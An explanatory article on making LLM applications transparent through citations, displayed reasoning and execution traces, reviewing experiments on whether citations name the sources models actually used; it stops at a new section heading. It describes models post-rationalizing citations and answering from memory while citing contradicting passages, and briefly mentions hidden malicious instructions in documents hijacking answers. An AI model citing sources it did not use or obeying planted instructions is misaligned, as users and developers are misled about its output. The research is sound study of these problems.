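# Citations, Displayed Reasoning and Execution Traces as Ways to Make LLM Applications Transparent

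## What citations, displayed reasoning and execution traces record

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Most people use these models through applications such as chatbots, search engines, coding assistants, and agents, in which a model works through a task in several steps using tools such as a web browser or a database. Developers try to make these applications transparent with three kinds of records, which can show how an application arrived at an answer. Citations point from statements in the answer to sources. Displayed reasoning is what the interface shows of the text the model generated before answering. An execution trace is a log of the application's steps in order, with inputs, outputs, tool calls and times.

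Researchers have not settled on a definition of transparency. In *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, Liao and Vaughan (2023) take it to mean enabling the relevant stakeholders to form an appropriate understanding of a model or system: what it can do, what its limits are, how it works, and how to use or control its output. They concentrate on what information the makers should disclose and do not cover the normative and social senses of the word.

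By this definition, a record is transparent to a particular audience for a particular purpose. Users need to understand an application well enough to control it and to rely on it to the right degree. Developers need to judge whether a model suits their product and then debug the application. Policymakers and outside auditors need enough insight to oversee it, and people affected by an output may need to know what recourse they have. These roles overlap. When someone writes an article with an LLM's help, Liao and Vaughan count both the writer and the readers as users of the output, and the people described in the article as an affected group with its own needs. A log that helps an engineer find a bug may not help any of these people.

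Liao and Vaughan also distinguish functional understanding (what a system can do) from mechanistic understanding (which parts and processes produce its output). Published test scores mostly serve functional understanding. Citations, displayed reasoning and execution traces concern a single answer, and developers present them as closer to mechanistic understanding, as records of the passages, reasoning and tool calls that led to that answer.

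An LLM application can include much more than the model. Liao and Vaughan give the example of a search engine that grounds an LLM's responses in conventional search results, and they describe applications with auxiliary models, plugins and filters around the main model. A change to any component can change how the whole application behaves, so they want transparency work to cover all the components and how they fit together. System design means everything the builder chooses around the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), including retrieval, prompts, search depth, logging and interface. Model size means the number of these weights, also called parameters. Larger models are often more capable, but capability also depends on training method, so size and capability should not be treated as the same thing. Some people claim that transparency depends more on system design than on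 model size, and the evidence on citations, displayed reasoning and execution traces is relevant to that claim.

The company that builds an application is often not the one that trained the model, as Liao and Vaughan point out, and may reach the model only through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The model's provider therefore holds the full reasoning text, the application's builder holds the log of the run, and the user sees only what they pass on. Asking the question again can't replace a missing record, because the same prompt can produce a different response and providers update models without always explaining what changed.

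### One question from start to finish

In an invented example, an employee asks her firm's HR assistant how many days of leave she has this year. She joined on 1 April and works three days a week.

The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system first fetches passages and the model then answers with those passages in its input. A search component compares the question with the firm's stored documents and returns three passages. The staff handbook gives full-time staff 30 days a year and part-time staff a proportional share. A guide for new joiners grants one twelfth of the annual figure for each remaining month. An old FAQ page tells staff to round fractions up to the next whole day.

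The application puts its standing instructions, the three passages and the question into one prompt and sends it to the model. The model first generates a chain of thought, the text that comes before the final answer. Here it is roughly "full-time is 30, three days out of five makes 18, nine months remain out of twelve, use the calculator". Then the model generates a request to a calculator tool with the expression 30 × 3/5 × 9/12. The model cannot run the calculator itself, so the application reads the request, does the calculation and puts the result, 13.5, into the input of a second call to the model. The model generates another line of reasoning, "fractions round up", and then the answer that she has 14 days of leave, with a citation to the staff handbook.

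The citation contains one sentence from the handbook. A citation has support if the cited passage backs the claim, whether or not the model used that passage, and this one has only partial support. If the employee clicks on it, she finds 30 days and a proportional share, from which she will calculate 18 days. The citation omits the rule for new joiners, the arithmetic and the rounding.

If the interface showed her the raw chain of thought, she would see the rounding. A summary such as "Worked out leave for a part-time employee who joined in April" would be accurate but would omit the rounding, the one step she might want to dispute.

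The firm's developers have the execution trace, but many logging tools leave out the content of messages by default, which makes the trace less useful. The table shows how much of the run each record retains, assuming the model's provider returns only a summary of the reasoning.

| Part of the run | Citation | Displayed summary | Execution trace, content off | Execution trace, content on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
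| Handbook passage | Exact sentence | "Part-time" | No | Full text |
| Guide for new joiners | No | "Joined in April" | No | Full text |
| FAQ on rounding | No | No | No | Full text |
| Calculator call | No | No | Tool's name, start and end time | Expression and result as well |
| Reasoning line "fractions round up" | No | No | No | No, only the summary |
| Model name, token counts, times | No | No | Yes | Yes |

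Even with content on, the execution trace does not show whether the FAQ affected the answer. A developer can see that the calculator returned 13.5, that the user received 14, and that the FAQ was in the model's input. But many employers round leave up, and the model may have learned to do the same in training. A record is faithful if it names what actually produced the answer, and no amount of logging around the model can guarantee that.

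The distinction affects how developers fix the assistant. Suppose the firm withdrew its rounding rule two years ago but forgot to delete the FAQ page. Deleting the page will fix the assistant if the page caused the rounding. If the rounding came from training, the assistant will keep rounding up, and the developers will need to add a new instruction to the prompt.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, is built around a version of this point. It represents an agent's run as a graph whose nodes are pieces of evidence (queries, documents, tool outputs, claims) and steps of execution, and whose edges are typed to distinguish relations such as "supports" and "caused". Wang and colleagues derive a smaller view from that graph, which keeps the links that bear on whether evidence supports or contradicts a claim and drops the causal and procedural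 ones. This support view does not show how the agent ran, because two quite different runs can share the same one. Nor does a causal link show that evidence supports a claim. A tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, and a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action while supporting nothing, as with the withdrawn FAQ. Wang and colleagues use the term "attributable hallucination" for a claim whose content derives from a source that does not support it, so a link can lead to the right document even when the conclusion drawn from it is wrong.

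### Three ways to attach a source

The simplest way to produce citations is to have the model write them. The builder numbers the passages in the prompt and instructs the model to put a passage number after each claim. Because the model generates these numbers like the rest of the answer, it may attach the wrong number, leave one out, or make up one that matches no passage. Software can catch a made-up number with a lookup, but somebody has to read the cited passage to catch a wrong one. These citations also tend to point to a whole passage or web page, so the reader has to find the relevant sentence.

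A builder can instead match sources to a finished answer. The model writes its text without citations, then a separate component splits the text into claims and searches for a passage that supports each one. The component may use an LLM judge, a language model that scores outputs, to rate whether a passage supports the claim. This works with any model, even one that answered without documents, and it can find better support than the model originally had. But the citations don't show where the answer came from, because the search for sources began after the answer was written.

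In the HR example, such a component might well help the employee more than the assistant did, because it would search for a passage on rounding and attach the FAQ. She could then check the whole calculation, but she still would not know whether the FAQ was the reason for the 14.

A model that writes its own citation markers can end up in the same position. It may settle on an answer first and then attach a source that seems to fit, which is called post-rationalization. Researchers have found signs of this in experiments. Such a citation looks the same on the page as any other.

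In the third method, the interface returns the exact place in the source. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers this through its API and explains the mechanism in *Citations*. The developer attaches documents to a request and turns citations on for all of them or none. The system splits plain text and PDF text into sentences, the smallest units the model can cite. The model generates its answer with citations in a fixed internal format, and software converts them into quoted text plus a location. The answer comes back as a series of text blocks, each of which may include a list of citations.

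Anthropic's example uses a two-sentence document, "The grass is green. The sky is blue." For the claim that the grass is green, the interface returns the quotation, the document's index and the character positions 0 to 20. For the claim that the sky is blue, it returns positions 20 to 36. Counting starts from zero, and the end position is the first character after the quotation, so the first sentence ends at 20 and the second begins there. For PDFs, the location is a range of pages. Developers who want a different unit, such as a single line of an interview transcript, can supply their own blocks, which the system cites by number.

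The software fills in the quoted words from the location, so they do not count towards the tokens that the model generates. This should make misquotation rare, and it gives the reader a sentence to check instead of a page. But the model still chooses the sentence, so an accurate quotation can fail to support the claim beside it. The model can also post-rationalize as easily when it cites character positions as when it cites numbers.

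The documentation also shows that citations cannot point to everything the model reads. Developers can give each document a title and a context field, which the model reads but cannot cite. If the HR department had noted in the context field that its FAQ was out of date, the note could have shaped the answer, but no citation could have pointed to it. The system also cannot cite images or scanned PDFs without extractable text. When a prompt restricts output to JSON, a structured data format, the response may contain few citations or none. Anthropic advises developers who extract data in this way to check that every field has both a value and at least one citation, since the API guarantees neither.

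All three methods get harder to check as answers grow. A deep research agent is a system that searches many times and writes a long report with citations. Its report may draw on pages that it opened, pages that appeared only in its search results, and pages that it read early but no longer has in its input when it writes the sentence that cites them. A user can check a dozen links, but with a hundred or more, most users will have to trust the list or check only a sample.

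### What providers show of the reasoning

An interface can display the raw chain of thought, a summary of it, or nothing. If something is missing from the summary, the reader cannot tell whether the model never generated it or the summary omitted it.

The model's provider decides what the API returns from the chain of thought, and the application's builder decides how much of that to show the user. Providers' developer documentation therefore describes only what a builder could show.

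OpenAI does not show developers the raw reasoning text of its hosted models. Its current developer guide, which recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for most reasoning work, describes "internal reasoning tokens" that the model generates before the response. Developers can request a summary of these tokens on models that support it. *Why Does Reasoning Summaries Do This?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, quotes documentation from the time of GPT-5, according to which the response contains no summary unless the developer explicitly opts in.

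Opting in did not always produce a summary. In another thread, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, developers complained of missing summaries with o3, an older reasoning model. A reply, apparently from OpenAI staff, called the behaviour known and expected under certain conditions, particularly when the request included tools. That condition is awkward because developers have the most to explain when a run uses tools. The reply added that summaries also required a verified organization, and it promised improvements, so current models may behave better.

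Unlike users of OpenAI's hosted models, anyone who downloads and runs its open-weight models, gpt-oss, has the raw chain of thought. According to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, the model generates its reasoning in a channel named "analysis" and its answer in a channel named "final". Once the model has given a final answer, the software should drop the earlier analysis text from the input for later turns. While a tool call is still open, the software should keep that text because the model needs it to continue. An operator who wants a lasting record must therefore save the analysis text outside the conversation. On the same page, OpenAI says its hosted models will not offer the raw text "for the time being".

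Anthropic states more categorically that what developers see is "never the raw chain of thought". Its API returns reasoning in units called thinking blocks, whose readable text is a summary. Developers receive this summary when the display setting is "summarized". When it is "omitted", the default for many models, the block's text field is empty. Developers pay the same with either setting. Anthropic's *Migration guide* lists Claude Opus 5 among the models that default to "omitted" and warns that the empty blocks can break code that expects the answer to come first.

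The reasoning passes through the developer's system, but the developer cannot read it. A help page from Anthropic describes the thinking blocks as encrypted. Developers send them back with each new turn so that the model has the full context of the conversation. For some accounts, the API now returns an error if anyone has altered the instructions, tools or messages that came before a block. A developer can therefore store the encrypted reasoning behind every answer but cannot tell a customer or an auditor what it contains.

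In 2025, Google's Gemini API offered summaries of the model's thoughts on request. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, returned the full chain of thought of its R1 model through its API, in a field separate from the answer, and also published R1's weights. Providers change what they show as they release new models, so these examples are weak evidence of what either company shows in late 2026.

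An agent's displayed reasoning can also be split into several stretches instead of appearing as one block before the answer. According to a GPT-5.5-era edition of OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models*, such models can produce visible output before and between stretches of reasoning, and can reason between tool calls. Anthropic describes the same pattern for Claude. In the HR example, the model reasoned once before using the calculator and once after, and the rounding appeared only in the second stretch. An interface that showed only the first stretch would have left out the step that set the final number.

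### How an execution trace is built

Engineers logged the paths of requests through complicated software well before LLMs, and builders of LLM applications have largely adopted their methods. Many use OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for the data that software emits about its operation.

The basic unit of an execution trace is the span, which logs one step. In OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, each span has a name, start and end times, its own identifier, an identifier shared by every span in the same run, and the identifier of its parent, the step that started it. The root span has no parent and covers the whole operation. A viewer can use the parent identifiers to rebuild the run as a tree, even when the spans come from different programs on different machines, because each program passes the shared identifier along with its request. When a step queues a job to run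 later, developers can record a link from one execution trace to another.

A span can also carry attributes, which are named values such as the model's name, and events, which are messages with a time stamp. For LLM applications the project has drawn up conventions that fix the names, so that one company's tools can read another's logs. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows the typical result for a coding assistant: a top-level span for the call to the agent, and beneath it a "chat" span for each call to the model and an "execute_tool" span for each use of a tool. The conventions define spans for retrieval too. With invented identifiers and times, the HR assistant's run would look like this:

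```
span                          id   parent   start    end
invoke_agent hr-assistant     a1   none     0.0 s    6.2 s
  retrieval staff-documents   b1   a1       0.1 s    0.4 s
  chat                        b2   a1       0.5 s    3.6 s
  execute_tool calculator     b3   a1       3.7 s    3.8 s
  chat                        b4   a1       3.9 s    6.1 s
```

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires a span for a model call to record the type of operation and the provider. The span should also include the model's name when it is available, with separate fields for the model that the application requested and the model that responded. Having both fields helps when a provider routes requests to a newer version without announcing it. The conventions also recommend recording token counts, settings such as temperature (which controls how much the output varies),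 and the reason why the model stopped. In the run above, the first "chat" span would show that the model stopped to call a tool, and the last would show that it had finished.

Some of these values are less reliable than they look in a log viewer. OpenTelemetry warns that the provider's name reflects the logging software's "best knowledge" and may differ from the actual provider, since many companies offer models through the same interface. A span's status can also mislead, because the default, "Unset", means that the operation completed without an error such as a timeout or a failed connection. A search that returns an obsolete FAQ and a model call that generates a false answer can both have this status.

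Execution traces can also omit tool calls. Application code often runs tools directly, where automatic logging does not record them, and OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add spans for those calls by hand. If nobody does, the trace has no entry for the call, and a reader cannot tell whether the tool ran.

The largest omissions from execution traces are deliberate. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, logging software should not capture instructions, user messages or model outputs by default, but developers can opt in. This content is often long and often sensitive, and OpenTelemetry cites high storage costs, regulatory requirements and the need to give different people access to operational data and to user data. The text of search queries, the list of retrieved documents, tool call arguments and tool results are also opt-in. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework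 spans* makes an agent's system instructions opt-in as well.

Developers who want the content can write it onto the spans, or store it elsewhere under separate access controls and put only a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry considers writing it onto the spans best where volumes are manageable and privacy rules either do not apply or are met by the storage, as in testing before release. It recommends separate storage for live systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern. In both cases, logging software may include an option to truncate long messages. Many operators also sample, keeping the spans of only some runs.

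Opting in to the retrieval record alone may not preserve the text the model received. Under the conventions, the record should include at least an identifier and a relevance score for each retrieved document, but the document's text is optional. If the HR department later edits or deletes its FAQ, the identifier will lead to the new wording or to nothing. The passage as the model received it would then be available only in the logged input messages, which require a separate opt-in.

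*Inside the LLM Call* opens with an agent that took 45 seconds to answer a simple question. An engineer can find out why from the default execution trace, because the recorded times will show a slow tool or a string of retries. But an employee can't use the same record to find out why she has 14 days of leave and not 13. The defaults suit the people who run the system and leave out most of what an auditor or a user with a complaint would find useful. Some laws, however, require certain operators to keep logs whatever the software's defaults.

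Products also differ in what they export. OpenTelemetry reports that VS Code Copilot, a coding assistant, emits full execution traces, that OpenAI's Codex exports log events and metrics, and that Anthropic's Claude Code exports metrics and log events, with support for execution traces still in beta. OpenTelemetry's conventions are still marked "Development", and the field names above could change. According to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, the conventions now have their own repository, where TrueFoundry (2026), a vendor of AI infrastructure, found no official release as of 21 August 2026. The company whose system is in question usually keeps the log, and Wang and colleagues found little reporting of safeguards that would reveal a later alteration.

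### Five questions for the evidence

These records can make an application transparent only if someone kept them and the person who needs them can see them. A record may exist but be hidden from that person. Many Claude models, for example, produce reasoning but by default send the developer an empty field in its place. If the logging software never captured a prompt, nobody can look it up later.

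A record is complete if it holds everything needed to explain an outcome, so its completeness depends on which outcome someone wants to explain. For example, start and end times are enough to explain a delay, but they don't help explain a wrong number.

People without access to the model can also check whether the cited sources support the claims, by reading the sources. Researchers can use an LLM judge to check thousands of citations this way, though the judge makes some errors.

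Researchers cannot tell whether a record is faithful just by reading it. To find out whether the FAQ passage caused the rounding, they have to remove it, ask the question again and check whether 13.5 still becomes 14. The same prompt can give different responses, so they need many runs with and without the passage. They can test displayed reasoning the same way, by changing something the answer depends on according to the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

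The last question is whether people can use the record. Users risk overreliance, which means accepting a system's answer when it is wrong. A citation or a fluent line of reasoning could reduce overreliance by prompting users to check the answer, or increase it by making a check seem unnecessary. Developers need the record for failure attribution, which means identifying the component and the step that caused a run to fail. This takes a minute or two with the HR assistant's five spans, but an agent that has worked for hours can leave thousands of spans to search.

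## Experiments on whether a citation names the source the model used

Suppose someone asks an assistant for the capital of Germany, and the search component returns a passage that begins "The capital of Germany is Berlin". The assistant answers "Berlin" and cites the passage. The passage supports the answer, but almost any language model can give that answer without reading anything. If the assistant did so and attached the passage afterwards, the citation is unfaithful.

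*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to distinguish support, which it calls correctness, from faithfulness. Under its definition, a citation is faithful if the system retrieved the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. The example also includes a document about Berlin's nightlife. A model that cites it for the claim about the capital has only matched the word "Berlin", so the citation is neither supported nor faithful. If a model uses a passage but misreads it, a citation to that passage also fails the definition, because the passage doesn't support the statement. That citation still names the source that produced the answer, though, and a developer would want to see it.

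The causal condition suggests two kinds of experiment. If a document caused an answer, changing the relevant fact in that document should change the answer or make the model use something else. If a citation shows which document the model used, adding irrelevant text to another document should not change the citation.

### Planting a phrase in another passage

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG, by adding irrelevant text to documents. The questions came from Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia. The model answered each question from five passages and cited them. The researchers then took a cited statement, usually a fragment of two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", appended it to a different document and ran the model again. Such a fragment is not evidence for anything on its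 own, so they treated a citation to the altered document as a sign of post-rationalization.

Command R+ cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was chosen at random, 57% when the model had rated it relevant but never cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. These percentages exclude the roughly one-third of runs in which the new answer no longer contained the original statement.

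The paper's main claim is that up to 57% of citations were post-rationalized. But Wallat and colleagues do not report how often the model cites the same documents without the planted text, so it is unclear how much of the 57% the planted text caused.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added that comparison and repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. The model answers a question from five passages and must end every sentence with exactly one citation. A program picks a cited sentence, finds the four consecutive words in it with the most characters, and appends them to a passage the sentence did not cite. The passage the sentence originally cited stays in the prompt. The model then answers again, and the program checks whether the sentence in the new answer most similar to the original now cites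 the altered passage.

In one case, Khan and Bhuyan asked the model who plays the Joker in the Batman film *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from an article on Ledger that describes the role. Passage 4, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. They then appended the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to passage 4 and asked again. The model gave the same answer in nearly the same words but now cited passage 4.

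To find out how much of this the planted phrase causes, they subtract the rate at which the model cites the passage without it:

```
attributable rate = P(cites the passage | phrase planted)
                  - P(cites the passage | phrase not planted)
```

For passages that the search returned and the sentence did not cite, the second term is zero by construction. Deleting the four words restores the original prompt, and the model always generates the likeliest next token, so it reproduces its original answer. That answer did not cite the passage for this sentence. The baseline model's results for these passages were as follows:

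| Dataset | Citations that moved | Attributable rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 52 of 371 | 14.0% | 10.4 to 17.8 |
| QAMPARI (questions with many answers) | 29 of 319 | 9.1% | 6.2 to 12.0 |
| HAGRID (information-seeking questions) | 64 of 433 | 14.8% | 11.8 to 18.2 |
| RAGTruth (web pages, longer answers) | 25 of 864 | 2.9% | 1.8 to 3.9 |

Khan and Bhuyan describe the result as roughly one citation in seven on the datasets based on Wikipedia. This fits NQ and HAGRID, but the rate was one in eleven on QAMPARI, which also uses Wikipedia. The much lower rate on RAGTruth could come from the web text or the longer answers, and four datasets are too few to tell which.

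They also planted phrases in passages taken from other questions. Here they had to measure the second term, because a model might cite the new passage even without a planted phrase. This happened in only 17 of 7,625 cases across all the models they tested.

The control mattered most for passages that the original answer had already cited for a different sentence. After planting, the baseline model cited these passages somewhere in its answer in 79% to 90% of cases. Without the planted phrase the rate was 100%, because the experimenters had chosen passages that the original answer cited. Planting therefore lowered the rate by 10 to 21 percentage points, so the high rate alone does not show post-rationalization. When the experimenters counted only citations attached to the sentence that supplied the phrase, the attributable rate was between 10.6% and 19.7%, and only RAGTruth had enough questions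 for a reliable estimate.

Wallat and colleagues aimed to count citations for the planted statement itself, so this artefact may not explain their 55%. They kept only the runs in which the old statement came back, but this does not replace a control. Khan and Bhuyan found that the four words came back in 60% to 74% of answers even when nobody had planted them, because the model tends to repeat itself.

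### Agents trained to give correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan tested whether training a model to answer correctly also makes its citations more faithful. They compared the baseline with Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning. The training rewarded each agent when an automatic checker found that its final answer matched a reference. Training also rewarded R-Search for steps in its search. None of the rewards depended on citations.

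The researchers switched off the agents' search and gave every model the same five passages. Search-R1 differed from the baseline by between -1.2 and +4.3 percentage points, depending on the dataset, and ReSearch by between -1.6 and +0.8. None of these differences was statistically significant. R-Search followed planted phrases more often than the baseline on all four datasets, but the difference was significant only on RAGTruth (5.9% against 2.9% for the baseline). It was not significant when the researchers planted the phrases in passages from other questions, or when they counted citations anywhere in the answer.

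They conclude that rewarding correct answers teaches a model nothing about citing honestly, but the data support only a weaker conclusion. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points, and a fall that large on NQ would mean that training had halved the rate. The confidence interval for Search-R1 on NQ runs from -6.9 to +4.2, so it barely excludes a halving and easily includes a reduction of a third. On RAGTruth, the baseline was 2.9%, so the rate could not have fallen by 7 points.

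The agents also worked in an unfamiliar format, since their developers had trained them to search over several turns. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, against 37% for the baseline, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. If it declined the questions hardest to cite for, its rate would look better than it should. Nobody trained a version on the same data without reinforcement learning, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the rewards from that of the data.

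### What the planting rate measures

Khan and Bhuyan measured how often a planted phrase moves a citation. They conclude that about one citation in seven is unfaithful, but the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful could be lower or higher.

It could be lower because people don't normally paste the answer's own words into another passage. In the original run, the model may well have taken Heath Ledger's name from the article on him, in which case its citation was faithful. The later citation to the cartoon shows that the model can be misled, but it doesn't show that the original citation was unfaithful. The planted words were also in passage 4, and the prompt told the model to answer using only the passages. Khan and Bhuyan accept that one could score the new citation as following this instruction, and they have not checked by hand how often that reading applies. The phrase always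 came at the end of a passage, so its position may also have affected which passage the model cited.

The true share of unfaithful citations could be higher, because a citation that does not change can still be unfaithful. If a model produced "Berlin" from memory and then chose the best-matching passage, it would cite the one about Germany's capital both before and after planting, and the test would not detect that the citation was unfaithful.

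The paper also warns that a reader who opens the cartoon summary will find the claim's wording there and be reassured. The wording is there only because the experimenters added it. The unedited summary doesn't mention Ledger, so a reader who checked it would know that something was wrong. The risk is more realistic where outsiders can edit the pages that a system retrieves, since a few well-chosen words might lead the system to cite a page with no useful information.

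The planting rate is still good evidence that matching words can lead a model to cite a worse source. It is also useful for comparing models under identical conditions.

### Changing the fact in the passage

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) ran the other kind of experiment in *Cited but Unused*. They found a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. Suppose the passages say that a bridge opened in 1932, and they change this to 1957. If the model now answers 1957, it took the date from the passages, but if it still answers 1932, it took the date from its training, and any citation it attaches points to a passage with a different date.

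They ran this on five sizes of Qwen2.5 and on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Depending on the model, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers that they could classify came from memory, with higher rates in the larger Qwen models. For Qwen2.5-7B, the baseline in the planting test, the rate was 8.2%, or 35 of 426 answers, and all 35 had a citation. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, answers from memory had citations about as often as answers from the passages, so a citation did not help to tell them apart.

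These rates also depend on how the passages are edited. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers from memory was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off, possibly because the model is less likely to repeat an implausible date. An earlier version of the test mistakenly left the true dates in the passages' titles. Some models took the date from there and appeared to be answering from memory, which roughly doubled the measured rates. In about a quarter of its records, the largest Qwen model reported the false date but also gave the one it had learned and wrote that the source looked wrong.

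Like planting, this test creates an unusual situation where the passages contradict the model's training. When the two agree, as they do for Berlin, a single run can't show which one produced the answer. But the results are evidence against the idea that a model ignores its passages whenever it already knows the answer. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages for 220 of its claims, yet it followed the edited passage in 191 of them.

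Abbas and colleagues also checked whether a standard support test could identify answers given from memory. The test used a model trained to judge whether one text implies another, and it did no better than chance on any of the six models. They explain this by saying that a model answering from memory chooses a citation that agrees with what it wrote, so the citation passes the test. That may be true in ordinary use, but it cannot explain this result, because the cited text in the edited passages never contained the number that Qwen2.5-7B gave from memory. The checker still missed the mismatch, though a person comparing 1932 with 1957 would have seen it at once. It seems to have been poor at comparing numbers, and three similar checkers did no better.

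### Components inside the model that control citations

Tests on inputs and outputs can show that a citation changes, but not why. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) examines the internals of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model received each question twice, once with a document that answers it ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with an unrelated document of the same grammatical form. The prompt told the model to cite the document if it was relevant and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation. In both runs the model could write "The capital of Uganda is Kampala". The next token was either an opening bracket, which starts a citation, or a full stop.

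The researchers used activation patching, which means copying the values one component computed in one run into the other run. They measured how far each copy shifted the model's preference between the bracket and the full stop, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the copy fully restored the behaviour of the run the values came from.

The citation depended on components in many layers, not on any single one. In the earliest layer, the model added information to its representation of "Uganda" in the document, and this information passed to the word "Uganda" in the question. Changing the internal values at that one word was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question's text was the same in both runs. Many components in the middle layers then added to the effect. Disrupting one of them, attention head 8 in layer 15, removed more than 60% of the citation behaviour.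 (An attention head moves information between positions in the text.) Later components, including head 13 in layer 24, raised the score of the bracket relative to that of the full stop.

van Dort and Heuss then turned these components up and down. Multiplying the output of the ones that promote citations by 1.2 recovered more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers. Multiplying the output of the ones that citations depend on by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents. On harder questions that need several documents, amplifying the components raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents, but only from 0.1% to 2.4%.

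They infer that whether the model cites a document depends largely on matching names between the document and the question, and that this matching runs alongside the process that produces the answer. The internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences on the citation, which supports this inference. The inference would fit the Heath Ledger case, in which four planted words gave a Batman passage the name it lacked, although that case involved a different model.

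The evidence for separate processes is incomplete because van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces its answers, so they could not compare that with how it chooses citations. The design also makes it hard to tell whether the model checks relevance or only matches names. The relevant document mentioned Uganda and answered the question, while the unrelated one did neither. A document about Uganda's rivers would distinguish the two explanations, since a model that only matches names should cite it when answering a question about Uganda's capital.

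### Removing passages and measuring the change

A researcher can also ignore the model's citations and measure how much each passage contributed to the answer. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls a source corroborative if it supports a statement and contributive if it helped to cause it. That paper focuses mainly on training data, while *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea of contribution to the text in the prompt.

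The method uses the probability that a model assigns to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. The researcher keeps the answer fixed, removes a passage and calculates the probability again. The passage's score is the drop in the logarithm of the probability.

In an invented example, an employee asks the HR assistant how many days of leave full-time staff get. The figure is 30 in both the handbook and the old FAQ, and it does not appear in the guide for new joiners.

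| Passages removed | Probability of "30 days" | Drop in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | |
| Guide for new joiners | 0.95 | 0 |
| Handbook | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| FAQ | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Handbook and FAQ | 0.10 | 2.25 |

Removing one passage at a time makes them all look unimportant, because the handbook and the FAQ can each substitute for the other. ContextCite avoids this by removing random combinations of passages. It converts each resulting probability *p* into a logit, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which has no upper or lower limit, and fits a linear model that gives every source a weight. In the example, the handbook raises the logit by about 0.7 when the FAQ is present and by about 4.8 when it is absent. If all combinations appear equally often in the data used to fit the model, the handbook's weight is the average of these two effects, about 2.8. The FAQ's weight is about 2.4 and the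 guide's is zero.

A real prompt has too many combinations to try them all, especially since ContextCite usually scores individual sentences. It therefore fits the weights with a penalty that pushes most of them to zero, assuming that only a few sentences matter to any one statement. In one case, 32 random combinations were enough for a prompt with 98 sentences. In tests on two small models, the sentences ContextCite picked were generally more influential than those picked by measures based on the model's attention or on similarity of meaning. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also hid malicious instructions in the documents, and ContextCite ranked the hidden text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. A developer could use this to find a passage that had hijacked an answer, even if the answer cited something else.

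The extra runs cost money, and *AttriBoT* (2024) explores ways to reduce the cost, such as substituting a smaller model. Developers who access a model through an API may be unable to use the method because it needs token probabilities, which many hosted models do not return.

Even with full access, a low score is ambiguous. If somebody removes the passage about Germany's capital, the model will still produce "Berlin" with near certainty, so the passage scores close to zero whether or not the model used it. Abbas and colleagues tested ContextCite on pairs of answers, one that their substitution test had classified as coming from memory and one as coming from the passages. Its scores ranked the pairs correctly about 51% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They argue that removing a passage measures how much it adds to an answer's probability, not where the answer came from. Their own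 best method compares the model's probabilities for the disputed number with and without the passages. It ranked such pairs correctly 79% of the time on average, but it mostly detected whether the model already knew the number. When they used it to flag answers from memory, more than half of the flags were wrong.

### When support is enough

A user who wants to know whether Berlin is the capital of Germany can check the cited passage, even if the model didn't use it. Worledge and colleagues therefore list question answering and fact checking as purposes for which a supporting source is enough. Sources matched to an answer after the model has written it can also serve these purposes.

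Users need support for the whole of a cited sentence. *CiteEval* (2025) gives the example of an answer saying that a network hub repeats everything it receives, whereas a switch is a more intelligent device that can direct traffic. The retrieved source supports the part about hubs, but the part about switches comes from the model's memory. A single citation at the end may lead readers to trust both. The evaluation scheme therefore uses the citation number 0 for facts from memory. Wallat and colleagues similarly suggest that a model answering from memory should cite itself or omit the citation.

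The reader also needs to be able to judge the source. Wallat and colleagues argue that it is not enough for a cited document to support the claim in law and medicine, where documents are complex and a reader may have to rely on the model having worked from them properly. This is a fair point about the limits of checking, but a faithful citation would only partly help such a reader, because a model can use a document and still misunderstand it.

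Faithfulness is essential when someone wants to change what the system does, as with the HR assistant's withdrawn FAQ. If the firm cuts leave from 30 days to 28 and updates the handbook, its developers need to know whether the assistant will follow the new text. The substitution test shows that a model can repeat the old number while citing the page that now contradicts it.

Worledge and colleagues say that debugging a model and auditing it for memorized training data both require both kinds of source. An auditor has to show that the output matches a training document and that the document influenced the output. They say that paying authors whose work a model was trained on requires only the sources that contributed, but the list has to be nearly complete because leaving out a major contributor could have legal consequences.

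## Experiments on whether the displayed reasoning produced the answer

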